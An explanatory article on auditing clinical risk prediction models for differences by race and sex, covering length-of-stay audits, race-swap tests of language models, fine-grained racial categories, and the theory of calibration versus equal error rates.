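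Few audits have examined predictions of long stays, but not because long stays are rare. Among the roughly 781 Black patients in Stanford's test data, about 188 would have had a long stay, compared with 45 who were readmitted and 15 who died. A comparison by race using these data would therefore be more precise for long stays than for readmission or death.

### The Stanford models

In the Stanford admissions that Pfohl and colleagues studied, stays of a week or more were more common among Black patients (24.0%) than among White patients (20.2%). The difference is far too large to be chance with this many patients, but the figures aren't adjusted for how ill the patients were. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly the same rates in a later version of the database with 212,140 patients. As with readmission,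 the higher rate among Black patients would by itself make a model's error rates differ between the two groups.

Pfohl and colleagues published the AUROC and calibration of their long-stay model by race only as graphs. They say that their models in general had small calibration errors in every group, and that these errors differed little between groups. The study's largest dataset, insurance records for 8.1 million patients, did not include race, so it could not be used to compare long-stay predictions by race.

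An earlier study of the same hospitals does give numbers. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, used 129,633 patients admitted since 2010. Their neural network made its prediction just before midnight on the day of admission, from past and current diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and test orders. It also had the patient's race as an input. The intervals below come from the Hanley-McNeil formula used earlier for readmission, applied to the tenth of patients in the test data:

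| Group | Stayed 7 days or more | Long stays in the test (estimated) | AUROC | Approximate 95% interval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.9% | 124 | 0.838 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.124 |
| White | 20.4% | 1,436 | 0.847 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.118 |
| Hispanic | 19.6% | 431 | 0.862 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.113 |
| Asian | 18.7% | 327 | 0.860 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.106 |
| Other | 20.0% | 220 | 0.824 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.122 |
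| Unknown | 20.1% | 72 | 0.900 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.104 |

The AUROC was 0.009 (plus or minus about 0.05) lower for Black patients than for White patients. This difference is much smaller than the 0.05 gap in the later Stanford readmission model, although the two intervals overlap.

Predictions for Black patients had the worst Brier score, but Black patients also had the highest rate of long stays, which raises the score by itself. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their group would score about 0.182 for Black patients and 0.162 for White patients. The neural network improved on that by 32% for Black patients and 27% for White patients. By this measure it did slightly better for Black patients, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If 22% of the Black patients in the test data had long stays instead of 24%, the improvement for them would fall to about 28%.

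These results don't show whether the model's probabilities were too high or too low for Black patients, because a Brier score doesn't measure the direction of errors. For death and readmission, the more consistent differences were in whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

### Smaller audits

Kakadiaris (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm*, tested a model that predicts which intensive-care patients in Boston will stay four days or more. The model used measurements and drugs from the first 24 hours, but not race. Its overall AUROC was about 0.86.

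Many patients lacked some of the measurements, so Kakadiaris built three versions of the model. One left the gaps in the data, and the others filled them with the mean or the median value:

| Missing values | Long stays identified, White (of 370) | Long stays identified, Black (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Left missing | 57% | 57% |
| Filled with the mean | 55% | 48% |
| Filled with the median | 53% | 58% |

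The two figures in the first row are equal, and the other rows differ in opposite directions, although the paper describes the first row as a "substantial difference" that persisted in the other versions. The figures for Black patients range from 48% to 58%, a difference of about six people. Even without that variation, a percentage based on 60 stays has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The figure for Hispanic patients is 47% in all three versions, or 8 of 17 patients.

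The results by race cover only 1,832 stays, while the overall results cover 9,156, so a larger comparison may have been possible with the same data. Kakadiaris also did not prevent stays by the same patient from appearing in both the training and test data, which may make the model look more accurate than it would be for new patients.

*Equitable Length of Stay Prediction for Patients with Learning Disabilities* (2024) examined 62,243 admissions of 9,618 patients in Wales who had learning disabilities and several long-term illnesses. The performance of its length-of-stay model differed notably between ethnic groups. However, the data included few records for minority patients, and many patients had no recorded ethnicity, so the study is weak evidence about hospital patients in general.

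More recent work covers related outcomes. For example, *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* (Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues, 2025) used 173,856 emergency department visits to predict who would wait at least 30 minutes. A long wait depends largely on how busy the department is, so results on waiting times cannot substitute for results on long stays.

### The University of Chicago model

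The University of Chicago's hospital wanted to shorten stays by sending patients home as soon as they were well enough. Its data analysts built a model to predict which patients were likely to leave early. The hospital planned to assign case managers to those patients to remove anything that might delay their discharge.

The analysts first used clinical data, then found that adding patients' postcodes made the model more accurate. Patients from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model gave them a lower chance of leaving early. Assigning case managers to the patients with the highest predicted chance of leaving early would have directed this help mainly to richer, White patients.

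*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) presents this story as a hypothetical case that draws on a real one in Chicago. Marshall Chin, a co-author, describes the real case in an interview, *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* (Wood, 2018). He describes what the model "would have" done, which suggests that the analysts noticed the problem before the hospital acted on the predictions. The analysts then worked with the hospital's diversity committee on a checklist for future models. Neither account reports the model's accuracy or how many patients it would have affected.

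The model predicted which patients would leave early, but the hospital needed to know whose stay a case manager could shorten. A patient who is well enough to leave but has no transport, or nobody to look after them at home, may go home several days sooner with a case manager's help, while one who is nearly certain to go home tomorrow gains little from it.

An invented example shows how better predictions can make this worse. Suppose half of a hospital's patients come from a rich district and half from a poor one. A case manager raises the share of patients who leave within two days from 80% to 82% in the rich district and from 40% to 60% in the poor one. The hospital can assign case managers to 100 patients.

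Without patients' postcodes, the model gives everyone a 60% chance of leaving early. The hospital in effect chooses at random, so it helps about 50 patients from each district and gets 11 extra early discharges (1 from the rich district and 10 from the poor one). Adding the postcode raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.71 and makes the probabilities correct for each district as well as on average. But all 100 places then go to the rich district, and the hospital gets only 2 extra early discharges. Giving all the places to the poor district would have produced 20.

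Auditors who checked only AUROC and calibration would find nothing wrong with the second model. To detect the problem, they would have to look at who receives help and, ideally, how much the help achieves. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest "equal allocation", in which each group gets a proportionate share of the help, perhaps after adjusting for differences in illness. In the example, that would bring the number of extra early discharges from 2 back up to 11, still well short of 20.

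Assigning case managers to the patients with the longest predicted stays instead might not work either, because many of them would be too ill to go home however well someone organised their discharge. Still, the choice of which patients to help matters a great deal for equity. Black patients at Stanford had more long stays, so with an accurate model, they would get more than their proportionate share of any help for likely long-stayers and less than their share of help for patients likely to leave early.

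### Language models that read clinical notes

The models described so far mostly use coded data such as diagnoses and test results. Language models such as NYUTron, developed at New York University's hospitals, can instead make predictions from doctors' notes. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained NYUTron on the notes of about 387,000 patients and adapted it to several tasks. Its AUROC was 0.95 for death in hospital, 0.80 for readmission within 30 days and 0.79 for length of stay, which it predicted in four bands.

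The paper breaks down NYUTron's readmission results by hospital department, age and New York borough, but not by race. The model became less accurate with each decade of age after 40 and performed similarly in every borough. The similarity across boroughs is mildly reassuring because their racial make-up differs. But each borough has large numbers of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, so the model could still perform differently for those groups within every borough.

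### Tests that change only the stated race

Some researchers use a different method, called a swap test, for language models. They give the model the same case several times, change only the patient's stated race, and compare the answers. A swap test is much easier to run than an audit because it needs no data on what happened to the patients.

In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models in medical report generation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict hospital stay, cost and survival from real patient cases. Both are general-purpose models that OpenAI has since replaced. They tended to predict longer stays, higher costs and better survival for White patients.

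*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) reports a larger swap test, of nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case appeared in 32 versions, one of which gave no information about the patient's social group. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Stated identity therefore still affected the answers of more recent models, but the test did not measure its effect on predicted length of stay or risk of death.

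The 2019 Stanford study tested the same idea in a more elaborate way, without a language model. Its researchers trained a program to compress each patient's record into a summary meant to contain no information about race. A second model then predicted a long stay from the summary and a race label, which the researchers changed. Changing the label to Black raised the predicted chance of a long stay on average, and changing it from Black to any other group lowered it. This held whether or not patients had long stays. The researchers caution that the result depends on their simulation, which may not match how race actually affects patients' records.

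A swap test cannot show which of two predictions is closer to the truth, so these results don't establish that the Stanford model was biased against Black patients or that the chatbots were biased the other way. Black patients at Stanford stayed longer on average, and if the summary left out some of the reasons, the race label would have served as a proxy for them. The Stanford model's higher predictions for Black patients might then have been more accurate than predictions that ignored race. Whether a hospital should want a model to use race this way is a separate question.

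A model can also pass a swap test and still be less accurate for one group. The HOSPITAL readmission score does not use race, so changing a patient's race cannot change the score, but it seems to understate Black patients' risk of readmission in Florida. A language model that ignored the stated race could make the same kind of error, because the rest of the note might describe some patients' risks better than others'.

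## Do the models differ by sex, and what do broad racial categories hide?

The audits show no consistent difference in performance between women and men. Most models rank patients by risk about equally well in both sexes, and where gaps appear, some favor women and others favor men. Broad racial categories may hide differences in performance within them. In one Boston emergency department, risk models' performance usually varied more within groups such as "Asian" or "Hispanic" than between them. Some racial groups are so small that researchers leave them out of audits.

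### Deaths among women and men

The intensive-care model that Röösli and colleagues tested worked about equally well for women and men in Boston, where its training data came from. At Stanford, it still ranked patients by risk similarly well for both sexes, but it underestimated women's risk more than men's.

In intensive care at Stanford, 11.6% of women's stays ended in death, compared with 9.2% of men's. In Boston the rates were almost equal (13.5% and 13.0%). The Stanford difference of 2.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The model's 17 inputs include height and weight but not sex or age, so if women at Stanford died more often because they were older, for example, the model could not have adjusted for that directly.

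After retraining on Stanford patients, the model still understated women's risk more than men's. It now ranked women by risk more accurately than it ranked men. Either result could be due to chance, because the test data probably included only about 45 deaths among women and 50 among men.

The eICU database gives a more precise comparison. Zhu and colleagues report these figures for their GroupFasterRisk scores and three older ones:

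| Score | AUROC, women / men | SMR, women / men | SMR, women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa | 0.869 / 0.876 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.98 |
| OASIS | 0.806 / 0.805 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SAPS II | 0.844 / 0.845 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 1.02 |
| GroupFasterRisk, 10 variables | 0.835 / 0.840 | 0.99 / 1.03 | 0.96 |
| GroupFasterRisk, 15 variables | 0.853 / 0.856 | 1.00 / 1.05 | 0.96 |
| GroupFasterRisk, 40 variables | 0.857 / 0.865 | 1.00 / 1.06 | 0.95 |

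No score's AUROC differed by more than 0.008 between the sexes. The new scores predicted women's deaths almost exactly but slightly understated men's risk, the opposite of the Stanford result. With perhaps 4,000 deaths among women and 5,000 among men, each ratio in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.04. Only the 40-variable score's gap between the sexes is clearly larger than chance would produce, yet that score had the smallest gap between Black and White patients of the three new ones.

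The older MIMIC-III model by Chen and colleagues made more errors for women than for men. Differences in death rates may explain this, as they may explain the model's gap by insurance. In the MIMIC-III patients that Pfohl and colleagues selected, 10.2% of women and 8.9% of men died in hospital. Among all adult inpatients at Stanford, men died more often than women, probably in part because many of the women were there to give birth. Counting errors could therefore make a model look better for women there.

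### Readmissions and long stays

Robinson (2020), in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index*, compared the two readmission scores in 1,781 discharges from one American hospital between 2015 and 2017. After about a quarter of the discharges, the patient returned to the same hospital within 30 days.

| Measure | LACE, women / men | HOSPITAL, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
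| FNR | 33% / 30% | 84% / 79% |
| FPR | 54% / 54% | 4% / 5% |
| Returned, of those labelled high risk | 30% / 31% | 59% / 57% |

The results are nearly identical for men and women, and neither difference in AUROC is statistically significant. But the study is too small to rule out a moderate gap in FNR, because the margin of error on that difference is 7 to 9 percentage points for each score. A score with an AUROC of 0.57 also ranks patients only slightly better than chance (0.5), so it couldn't rank one sex much less accurately unless its ranking for that sex were no better than chance, or worse.

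At Stanford, Pfohl and colleagues show the readmission model's AUROC by sex only in graphs, but they give a number for how far its predictions differed between women and men who were readmitted. That number implies that the two groups' average predicted risks were at most 0.6 percentage points apart, which gives little reason to think the model overlooked one sex much more than the other.

The clearest sex difference in ranking is for long stays at Stanford. Pfohl and colleagues (2019) report an AUROC of 0.864 for women and 0.829 for men. The margin of error for this difference is about 0.02 by the Hanley-McNeil formula, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's Brier score was also worse for men (0.136 compared with 0.099), mostly because they had more long stays (24.5% compared with 16.7%). Compared with predicting each sex's own rate of long stays for every patient, as in the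 earlier comparison by race, the model improved the score by 29% for women and 26% for men.

Childbirth may explain the gap in ranking too. Healthy women who go home soon after giving birth are easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients, so a group that contains both should have a high AUROC. Two other findings fit this explanation. The model ranked younger patients more accurately than older ones, with an AUROC of 0.885 for those under 30. In MIMIC-III, where few patients would be there for a routine birth, the sex difference in long stays nearly disappears, with 32.6% of women and 31.4% of men spending more than three days in intensive care. Repeating the Stanford comparison without maternity patients would be a simple way to test this.

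### Differences within racial groups

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided four broad categories (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) into 26 finer groups. They used 418,000 visits by adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC databases. Patients there can describe themselves as, for example, "Asian" or "Asian – Chinese".

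The researchers trained a logistic regression for each of three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%), and a critical outcome (6%), meaning death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. They also tested two existing scores based on vital signs and age. They judged performance by AUROC, false negative rate, false positive rate and the area under the precision-recall curve. This last measure tends to be higher in groups where the outcome is more common.

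The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each performance measure across the four broad groups. They also calculated it across the finer groups within each broad group and averaged the results. For the three trained models, the spread within broad groups was larger than the spread between them in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. An audit that compares only broad groups can therefore miss much of the variation in performance.

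The next table counts the broad groups, out of four, in which at least one finer group differed significantly from the broad group as a whole:

| Outcome | Precision-recall | AUROC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Critical outcome | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Return within 72 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

FPR differed in all 12 cases but AUROC in only six. Differences in base rates could explain many of these differences, and the study's results support that explanation. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding places in the White group, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole. The model missed more of their admissions and gave fewer false alarms, as even a correct score would in a lower-risk group. Across the 26 groups, outcome rates correlated with every measure except AUROC.

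Base rates can't fully explain the differences, because AUROC still varied in half of the cases and calibration error differed significantly between finer groups. Movva and colleagues found that rates of illness differed too. Hypothyroidism, for instance, was more common among Indian patients than among other Asian patients, and kidney failure was more common among Chinese patients. The same information could also correspond to different risks. In three of the four broad groups, the link between a nurse's urgency rating and the critical outcome varied between the finer groups.

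Chance may still inflate the spread within broad groups, because the finer groups are smaller. The researchers checked this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the finer ones, and they found the same pattern. But matching the average size doesn't fully correct for noise, which is greatest in the smallest groups. Korean patients made 774 visits, which at a 3% rate would include only about 23 returns within 72 hours. The result for admission is more reliable, since even small groups had hundreds of admissions.

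The study gives a reason to be careful about applying one hospital's result for "Black patients" elsewhere. At the Boston emergency department it covers, patients who identified as Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean made 17% of the visits by Black patients. They had fewer chronic illnesses than Black patients who gave no specific group, possibly because more of them were immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States. The study does not show how much the performance of the models discussed earlier varies within racial groups, because it covers only one department and its critical outcome is only partly about death.

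### Groups too small to report

Using finer racial categories doesn't help if researchers exclude the smaller groups. Sarkar and colleagues excluded Native American patients because there were so few. They had little choice in MIMIC-III, which had only 57, but eICU had 946, not far below the 1,189 Asian admissions they analysed in MIMIC-III. At eICU's overall death rate, there would have been about 80 deaths among those 946, enough to estimate a standardised mortality ratio with a margin of error of roughly 20%.

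Zhu and colleagues included Native American patients, who made up 0.68% of their eICU analysis. APACHE IVa had an SMR of 0.70 for them, the lowest of any group, compared with 0.73 for Black patients and 0.82 for White patients. The score could therefore overstate risk most for the group that the 2021 audit left out. But with perhaps 60 deaths, the SMR has a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.9, so the score may be no less accurate for Native American patients than for White patients.

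Merging small groups into "Other" also hides them, and can make the merged group's results misleading. In the 2019 Stanford data, 2.2% of patients classed as "Other" died, as did 7.2% of those whose race was unknown. The later Stanford study had no "unknown" category, and 3.3% of its "Other" patients died. Combining the two earlier groups gives a death rate of 3.4%, so the later study probably merged them. If it did, the high death rate in "Other" is mainly due to patients whose race was unknown, and we can infer little from it about the Native American and Pacific Islander patients in the same category.

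### Errors in recorded race and ethnicity

Patients' race is often wrong, incomplete or missing in American health records, according to research cited by Movva and colleagues. Stanford researchers reported in 2022 that the race recorded at one of the university's family medicine clinics often differed from patients' own descriptions. Eight of the ten clinicians and programme leaders the researchers surveyed named poor demographic data as an obstacle to routine audits.

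Random errors in recorded race usually make a real difference between groups look smaller rather than create a false one. The effect can be small for large groups. If one in ten eICU patients recorded as Black were actually White, correcting the records would lower APACHE IVa's SMR for Black patients only from 0.67 to about 0.66.

Errors in recording race can distort results far more for small groups. If hospitals had wrongly recorded one in 200 of eICU's roughly 100,000 White patients as Native American, those 500 or so people would make up more than half of the 946 in that category. A model that seemed to perform well for Native American patients could then be performing well mainly for misrecorded White patients.

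Errors in recorded race that are related to the outcome can create or hide a gap between groups, whatever the size of the group. The high death rate among Stanford patients of unknown race suggests that at least the missing entries are not random. One plausible reason is that staff have less chance to ask about race when patients arrive unconscious and die soon afterwards.

### Race and sex together

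A model could work well for women overall and for Hispanic patients overall but fail Hispanic women. Finding such a problem takes even more data. For example, splitting the roughly 15 deaths expected among Black patients in Stanford's test data by sex would leave only about seven in each group.

The same Stanford researchers examined combined groups in their 2022 audit of Epic's End-of-Life Index and Stanford's own model, both meant to prompt conversations about patients' wishes for care near the end of life. Waiting a year or more to see who died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year (two years in primary care). They used an answer of "no" as the outcome in place of death.

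Neither model performed differently by sex alone. The most striking result for a group defined by more than one characteristic came from 150 records of cancer inpatients. Among patients whose deaths would not have surprised the clinicians, Epic's index labelled 27% as high risk, but only 2 of the 22 Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", and none of the 13 men among those 22.

The researchers present this as an example of a problem that separate analyses by race and sex would miss. But the evidence for a difference between the men and women is weak. If two of the 22 had been picked at random, there would be a 16% chance that both were women. The lower rate for the whole group is somewhat better supported, but it came from one of many comparisons, some patients appeared more than once, and two doctors supplied all the answers. The audit also can't establish whether the index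 underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors overestimated it.

Results in general medicine also point to disagreement over Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", but in the opposite direction. There the clinicians agreed with only 29% of the Stanford model's high-risk labels for this group, compared with 80% overall. The audit took about 115 hours of work, and many of the combined groups still had fewer than ten patients from whom to calculate a result.

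## Does a performance gap show a flaw in the model?

A performance gap does not by itself show that a model is flawed. Even a model that gives every patient the most accurate probability the data allow will usually have different error rates and AUROCs in groups that differ in age or illness. A difference in outcomes between groups of patients with the same score is much stronger evidence of a flaw. But a gap can harm patients even when the model is as accurate as the data allow, which is partly why researchers disagree about what a gap means.

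### Two views of unequal performance

Some researchers treat any gap as a warning because the model's errors fall more heavily on the group with worse performance. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026) argues that models can create or amplify inequities when their errors, calibration or ranking differ between groups.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences, using the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If every defendant labelled high risk gets the same extra time, then among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average sentence between Black and White defendants is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

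A rule for rationing ventilators could work the same way. If the scores in the earlier example of groups A and B predicted death, and a hospital refused ventilators to everyone with the higher score, it would turn away 16% of the potential survivors in group A and 44% of those in group B, even though all the predicted probabilities were correct.

Other researchers think that equal performance is the wrong thing to expect. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that social conditions give groups different patterns of illness, so even the best possible model will perform differently across them. (Stephen Pfohl also led the Stanford audits.)

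The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the consequences of a performance gap and the other is about its cause. A hospital may have good reason to change how it uses a score even if nobody can improve the score.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The dispute over the COMPAS risk score began when journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often whatever their race. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and when rates differ like this, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have the same false positive and false negative rates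 for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores in general. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

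All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The reasoning is short. If a score is calibrated in a group with base rate p, its average over the whole group is p. Let y be the average score of patients who have the outcome, and x the average score of those who do not. Then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and so p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y)

Suppose the average risk score in each of two groups equals the group's base rate, the share of its patients who have the outcome. If patients with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do patients without it, the base rates must be equal too. The exception is perfect prediction, which scores every patient with the outcome 1 and every other patient 0, so the average score equals the base rate whatever that rate is. The result applies however someone arrives at the scores, so doctors' own estimates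 of risk face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions cannot all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The theorem concerns average scores, and a small gap in average scores can mean a large gap in error rates. For LACE in Maryland, under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the average calibrated scores of Black and White patients who returned to hospital would differ by only about 2 percentage points, but the false negative rates for the two groups would differ by about 8 points.

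Chouldechova gives an equation for error rates at a cut-off. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients labelled high risk who go on to have the outcome:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a readmission score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 60% for both Black and White patients in Florida. Because 17.1% of Black patients and 13.9% of White patients are readmitted, the score's false positive rate must be 19% for Black patients and 15% for White patients. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a developer can equalise the PPV and the FNR, but only by accepting different false positive rates.

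### How case mix affects the AUROC

The AUROC depends on how varied a group's patients are, as the example of group C showed, and the effect can be large in real patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a study of a heart disease model in several populations, in which each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age raised the AUROC by about 0.05. That is as large as the gap between Black and White patients in Stanford's readmission model.

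Patients' average age can also affect how accurately a model ranks them. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the model of 30-day mortality tested on MIMIC-IV had an AUROC of 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 and over. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model called PRISM, whose AUROC was 0.93 in the age band with the lowest outcome rate (27%) and 0.87 in the band with the highest (60%). The paper describes this as consistent with case mix but not proof of it. Black patients in American intensive care are younger on average than White patients, so a model could rank them more accurately for that reason alone.

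*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* tested this kind of explanation. Two opioid prediction models had a higher AUROC for Black patients than for White patients, although only one difference was statistically significant. The Black patients varied more than the White patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and social disadvantage. When the researchers selected White patients with similar characteristics to the Black patients, the AUROC for this group was higher than for White patients as a whole and close to the figure for Black patients.

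Differences between the patients could therefore account for much of the gap, though the researchers could not fully separate these differences from the effect of the model. A high AUROC for Black patients also does not prove that a model works well for them, because a group with many patients at very high or very low risk is easy to rank.

An auditor can check for the effect of case mix without matching patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUROC a model would have in a group if all its predicted probabilities for that group were correct. If the actual AUROC is well below the benchmark, the model fits that group poorly. For groups A and B the benchmarks are 0.63 and 0.66, the same as the actual AUROCs, so the difference between the groups is entirely due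 to case mix.

### Ranking two groups on one list

In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) proposed the cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, to measure how a model ranks patients from different groups against each other, which within-group AUROCs don't show. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from one group who has the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen patient from the other group who doesn't have it. Swapping the groups gives a second figure to compare with the first.

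In data from the Framingham study, a model that predicted coronary heart disease within ten years in 4,658 people had an AUROC of 0.768 for both women and men. But it ranked a man who developed the disease above a woman who did not 80% of the time, and a woman who developed it above a man who did not 74% of the time. If doctors had used the ranking to allocate preventive care, women who needed it would have been more likely than men who needed it to lose out to someone who did not.

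This is a real disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the model underestimated women's risk. Groups A and B, whose probabilities are all correct, have a much wider gap. A patient from group B who returns to hospital outranks a patient from group A who does not 79% of the time, counting ties as half. When the returning patient is from group A and the other is from group B, the figure is 50%, no better than chance. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap unfair when base rates differ assumes that patients in both groups should still face the same chance of being misranked.

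Pfohl and colleagues used a version of the xAUC in their 2020 study of Stanford patients and found differences between groups in models whose calibration errors were mostly small. One would expect this result if base rates and case mix caused the differences. The measure is still in use, and a recent scoping review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, covers it.

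### Three ways in which groups can differ

The 2025 paper by Pfohl and colleagues generalizes the case-mix argument. It starts with an ideal model that gives each patient the true probability of the outcome, given the variables in the record, and so has no errors due to small samples or poor design. The researchers then work out how this model would perform in two groups under different assumptions about how the groups differ.

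**Covariate shift** means that the groups differ in their recorded characteristics, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk. Suppose Black patients in intensive care are younger than White patients, but Black and White patients of the same age with the same test results are equally likely to die. The ideal model doesn't need race as an input, and its probabilities are correct for both groups. Its error rates still differ, because a larger share of one group is at high risk.

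Under **outcome shift**, patients in two groups have the same recorded characteristics but different risks, because something missing from the record affects the outcome. For example, two groups of heart failure patients might have the same ages, test results and past admissions, but patients in one group might more often live alone. They would then return to hospital more often than their records suggest. A model that doesn't include the patient's group can only predict the average of the two risks. It therefore understates the risk in one group and overstates it in the other, which is the pattern of the HOSPITAL score's errors in Florida.

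**Label shift** applies when the outcome causes the recorded measurements. A model that detects existing sepsis is a better example than one that predicts death or readmission, because those outcomes come after the measurements. Sepsis might be more common in one group but produce the same signs in everyone who has it.

Suppose a set of signs appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, whatever their group. A model that uses only these signs has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. But if 10% of the first group and 20% of the second have sepsis, then among patients with the signs, 47% of the first group and 67% of the second have it. If the groups are equal in size, a model that ignores group membership would give all of these patients a probability of 59%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. An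 auditor who looked only at error rates would miss this problem.

The table shows what to expect of the ideal model in each case when base rates differ:

| How the groups differ | Ideal model without group membership | Ideal model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibrated in both groups; error rates generally differ | The same |
| Outcome shift | Miscalibrated within groups; error rates generally differ | Calibrated in both groups; error rates generally differ |
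| Label shift | Miscalibrated within groups; error rates equal | Calibrated in both groups; error rates generally differ |

Pfohl and colleagues also consider groups in which an illness is equally common but produces different signs, and groups that differ in several ways at once. In all of these cases, even the ideal model may perform better in one group than in the other on some measures, because some patients' outcomes are harder to predict than others'. A prediction of survival will be right 98% of the time for patients with a 2% risk of dying, but any model will be wrong half the time for patients with a 50% risk. A group with more patients near 50% will therefore have more errors, and only better information about those patients can prevent this.

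### Reweighting patients, and when it fails

Pfohl and colleagues suggest testing whether a known difference between groups, such as age, explains a gap. An auditor reweights the whole patient population to resemble one group in age, giving each patient a weight proportional to the probability that someone of that age belongs to the group. The auditor then recalculates the model's performance and compares it with the model's actual performance in the group.

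For example, suppose a model mislabels 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. If 80% of one group and 50% of another are younger, the model will mislabel 9% of the first group and 15% of the second. Reweighting the whole population to match the second group's ages also gives 15%, so age explains the gap. If the model instead mislabeled 18% of the second group, age would leave 3 percentage points unexplained.

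An auditor could match patients on all the model's inputs, on the outcome or on the score. If the model does not use group membership, matching on the inputs should remove the gap under covariate shift, and matching on the outcome should remove it under label shift. Matching on the score tests whether patients with the same score have the same outcomes in every group, which is useful even when the auditor does not know what kind of shift is present.

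The method can also hide a flaw in a model. Part of SOFA's racial gap arises because the score leaves out age. Matching patients by age would remove that part, and an auditor might conclude that the score was not at fault, even though its developers could have included age. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms. Reweighting can show that a gap follows from a difference between the groups, but not that a better model would have had the same gap.

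The test can fail completely if the data leave out some patients in a biased way. If inclusion depends only on characteristics that the ideal model uses, the model's probabilities are still correct for the patients left out. They can be wrong if inclusion depends on the outcome. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other.

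Among people with a true risk of 20%, the outcome would then appear in the data about 14% of the time in the first group and 7% in the second. A model that learned these figures would pass any calibration test on the same data but would still understate the true risk in both groups, and by more in the second.

A similar distortion could occur in a hospital audit that excludes patients of unknown race, who had unusually high death rates in the Boston and Stanford data. Auditors could not detect the distortion from the remaining data.

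The 2025 paper tested its method on simulated data and census records from California, not hospital data. The simulations largely confirmed the theory. In the census records, the researchers predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in performance when predicting income than when predicting insurance. These results support the method, but they can't show how much of any performance gap between groups of hospital patients is due to case mix. The argument also assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict, which is doubtful for some hospital models, as a later section explains.

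### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) assume the opposite, that every gap is a problem, and ask what would reduce it. They divide a model's expected error in each group into three parts, which they define by what would happen if the same kind of model were trained many times on different random samples of patients.

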